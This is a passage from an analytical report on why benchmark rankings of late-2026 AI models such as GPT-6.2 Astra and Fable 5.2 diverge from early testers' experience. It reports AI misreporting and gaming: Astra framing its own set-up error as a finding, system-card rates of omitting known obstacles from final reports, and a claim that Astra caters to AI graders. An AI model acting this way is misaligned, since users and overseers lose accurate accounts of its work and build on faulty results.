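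Much of the lead may also come from one field, alignment, where GDPx tests behavior such as whether a model asks permission before acting. Astra scored 37.6% on these tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. If the eleven fields have equal weight, this difference accounts for 2.6 of the 2.9 points between the two models. OpenAI's lead doesn't depend on alignment alone, though, because it also led a second version of the ranking that left out alignment, cybersecurity and biology and gave credit for partly finished work.

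Kan and colleagues found that Astra was bad at software engineering, even though it led overall. Its predecessor had a similar weakness. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke down Epoch AI's index by subject:

| Model | Overall index | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra's record mathematics score of 170 helped put it ahead overall. A programmer choosing between these models by the overall index would have picked the one with the lower programming score. The disagreement over GPT-6.2 Astra therefore arose partly because Browne used it for programming, while the rankings also covered science, law and much else.

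### How a high score and a bad week can both be real

Benchmarks mostly use tasks with a clear goal and a gradable answer. A long project requires working out what the user wants, noticing when an approach has failed and deciding when the work is good enough. Epoch AI built a test closer to this kind of work, using tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research. The October version gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

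Epoch AI judged the models' work by the standards it applies to its employees, with a score of 100% meaning that it could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work from these two models or sent it back for revision.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own set-up, so its summary would have misled readers even if all the code ran.

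In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the employee standard. This is evidence against a broad reading of OpenAI's promise about professional standards, but it comes from a few tasks at one research organisation. The models can meet the standard on simpler work. Epoch AI had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

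Average scores can also hide how rarely a model finishes a whole job. Rox, which launched a benchmark of 36 sales tasks, reported average scores of about 85% to 91% for most leading models. They fully completed only about 30% of the tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026). Both figures can be true because a model that meets each of a task's n independent requirements with probability p meets all of them with probability pⁿ.

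| Chance of meeting each requirement | All of 5 | All of 11 | All of 30 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 31% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 97% | 86% | 72% | 40% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

Real requirements aren't independent, and a model can go back and correct a mistake. But an eleven-day project has far more than eleven steps, so a small error rate that hardly affects a benchmark score can ruin the project if the model doesn't notice its errors.

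Testing each question only once can also hide inconsistent performance. A model with a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt has only an 86% chance of answering it correctly five times in a row. A tester might see Astra solve a problem that every other model had failed to solve, then give up on a simple one an hour later.

Automatic marking usually misses problems like the confusing summaries in the complaint. A program that runs a model's code doesn't read the model's explanation of it, so the model gets the same mark whether the explanation is clear, confusing or false. Users often depend on that explanation because they don't have time to read all the code.

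OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, includes a measure of this problem. The model left a known obstacle out of its final report in 22.28% of coding tasks, compared with 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra. If a user's tasks resembled OpenAI's, the chance of at least one such omission in ten reports would be 92% with the new model and 69% with the old one. OpenAI reported this result itself, but it had no commercial reason to exaggerate it.

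The omissions also help explain how a project could go wrong for days. If a model marks a repair as finished but leaves out the test it couldn't pass, the user builds the next step on faulty work. On a benchmark with separate tasks, the same fault loses one mark and doesn't affect the next task.

Costs can mislead in a similar way. Keverenge reports that Astra reached new highs on professional and scientific benchmarks at less than a third of its predecessor's cost per task, but that testers found saving tokens didn't always save time. Suppose the new model does a job for $3 instead of $10, but its user, whose time costs $60 an hour, needs 20 more minutes to understand and correct the work. The model saves $7 but uses $20 more of the user's time, so the job costs $13 more overall.

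### What users found after the release

Ordinary users had the finished model, so their experience helps test OpenAI's explanation that reviewers had missed the last changes. On November 19, Mowshowitz called the early feedback unpromising but thought it was too soon to judge. By November 27, he had found most reactions negative and concluded that the model could solve extremely hard problems but still struggle to work out what its user wanted. He held the same view on December 3 in *AI #197* (Zvi, 2026).

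This was one writer's informal impression of the reactions he had seen, mostly from people who post about AI. Still, the late changes seem a poor explanation for the bad reviews, because people who never used the older checkpoints had similar complaints.

Kan and colleagues defend the rankings. They argue that most people who comment on X don't work on problems hard enough to reveal what Astra can do, and that their opinions mainly reflect how pleasant a model is to use. They agree that OpenAI's new models are "extremely unpleasant to work with", which they blame on the way OpenAI trained them.

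Their argument is plausible for science and chip design, which few commentators could test. It is weaker for programming, where Astra did badly on their own benchmark. Besides being unpleasant to use, a model that misunderstands instructions may give its user the wrong result.

Another explanation, from Mowshowitz, is that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. If so, benchmarks with AI graders would overstate its value to people. He doesn't show how much this affected any particular ranking, and it couldn't explain the results on tests with fixed answers.

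Use since release has therefore supported both groups on different points. Nobody has produced good evidence that the rankings were wrong about Astra's ability on hard, well-defined problems. But the early testers gave buyers a better idea of what working with the model would be like, and a first warning that its high scores might not carry over to long programming projects.

### Why testers might be too kind

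Developers decide who gets early access and can leave a critic off the next list. Losing access would hurt a reviewer whose audience expects a verdict on launch day. In July 2026 an OpenAI employee remarked that many early testers feel that praise is expected of them, which can happen even if the developer never asks for it.

Early access is also worth money. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra before its September launch and then praised it as a fully capable AI engineer. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost more than $20,000. Heavy use can make a review better informed, but if the developer provides it free, the reviewer also has a reason to be grateful.

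Latent Space reported that many paying customers were frustrated in September because influencers had GPT-6 Astra before they did. Sympathetic testers described that model as a leap in ability, but independent aggregators and some researchers disagreed. Early testers are therefore not always more negative than the rankings.

An embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, lets reviewers work without racing one another. But all their reports appear before the public can check them, and the product may change between review and publication. OpenAI gave Fortune and other media an embargoed draft of the GPT-6 Astra announcement that listed a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published version listed 99.99%. OpenAI said such adjustments were normal because it always verifies results before publication. A reporter who had prepared an article from the draft would have had to check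 every number again at the deadline.

These pressures can make criticism stronger evidence than praise from the same tester. Testers who expect to lose something by criticising a model are less likely to do so without a reason. Mollick's criticism is especially useful because he had just praised a rival model, so habitual negativity is an unlikely explanation.

Critics can have incentives too. A harsh verdict on a famous product attracts viewers, and a tester with access to several developers' models risks less by offending one of them. A sincere critic can also be wrong about why a model failed. The cause might be an old checkpoint, an unsuitable harness or instructions written for another model. Users can misjudge how much time AI saves them, as the programmers in METR's study did, but they can more easily notice when a project has produced nothing useful.

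A developer planning to let Astra work unsupervised on an important program should take the failure in Browne's project seriously. But a single project, like a single successful proof, doesn't show how often to expect the same result; that would take many more projects.

### Customer quotations in launch announcements

Anthropic chose several waves of testimonials for its launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the first wave credited Mythos 5.2 with finding problems that other models miss and understanding what users intend. He thinks AI wrote the statements, though he found the later ones more substantial than in the past.

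Even if a customer sincerely approved a statement that a model drafted, its polished wording is weak evidence of how impressed the customer was. Readers should look instead for a task, a number and a comparison.

The design company Canva described testing GPT-6 Astra before its September launch. IT Brief UK presents this as an example of how large software companies try models on their own code, data and internal documents before deciding where to use them. The tests are useful evidence for Canva, which knows what its staff need. Canva's account would help other buyers more if it also described the jobs the company decided not to use the model for.

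Users are almost the only source for some claims, such as how clearly a model communicates. Anthropic said its testers found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 communicate more clearly than earlier models in the same families. Lack of clarity was one of the main complaints about Astra, and the standard rankings don't measure it. Anthropic could have made its claim much stronger by giving testers unlabeled answers from the old and new models and publishing how often they preferred each.

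### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, had a leading score but few users who could report on it. Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index on October 28, when only selected users had access. It scored nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Argon was already strong; five days earlier, Mantell and Stewart had reported that it tied Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index.

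The first-place ranking was good evidence that Google had reached the frontier, because an outside company had run the same tests on Google's model and its rivals. It was weaker evidence that customers should switch. Most of them couldn't try the model on long projects, so they could have missed the kinds of problems that Astra's testers reported.

Carbon ranked differently in later tests. It came fifth on GDPx in late November with 10.9%, according to Kan and colleagues. Two of the models above it, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out after its October ranking, so newer competition explains part of the fall. But Claude Opus 5.5, which was already available in October, had scored 12%. If every task counts equally, it led Carbon by only two or three tasks, too few to show which model is better.

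Carbon did much better on ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays in which models have to handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reported in December that Carbon completed 55.4% of the days, placing second of 18 models behind Fable 5.2 at 69.6%. Thirteen models scored below 20%. This is better evidence about long work than Carbon's place on a general index, and it suggests that its October score did not just reflect skill at short tests. Neither later test repeats the October one, so they can't show whether Google changed the model in between.
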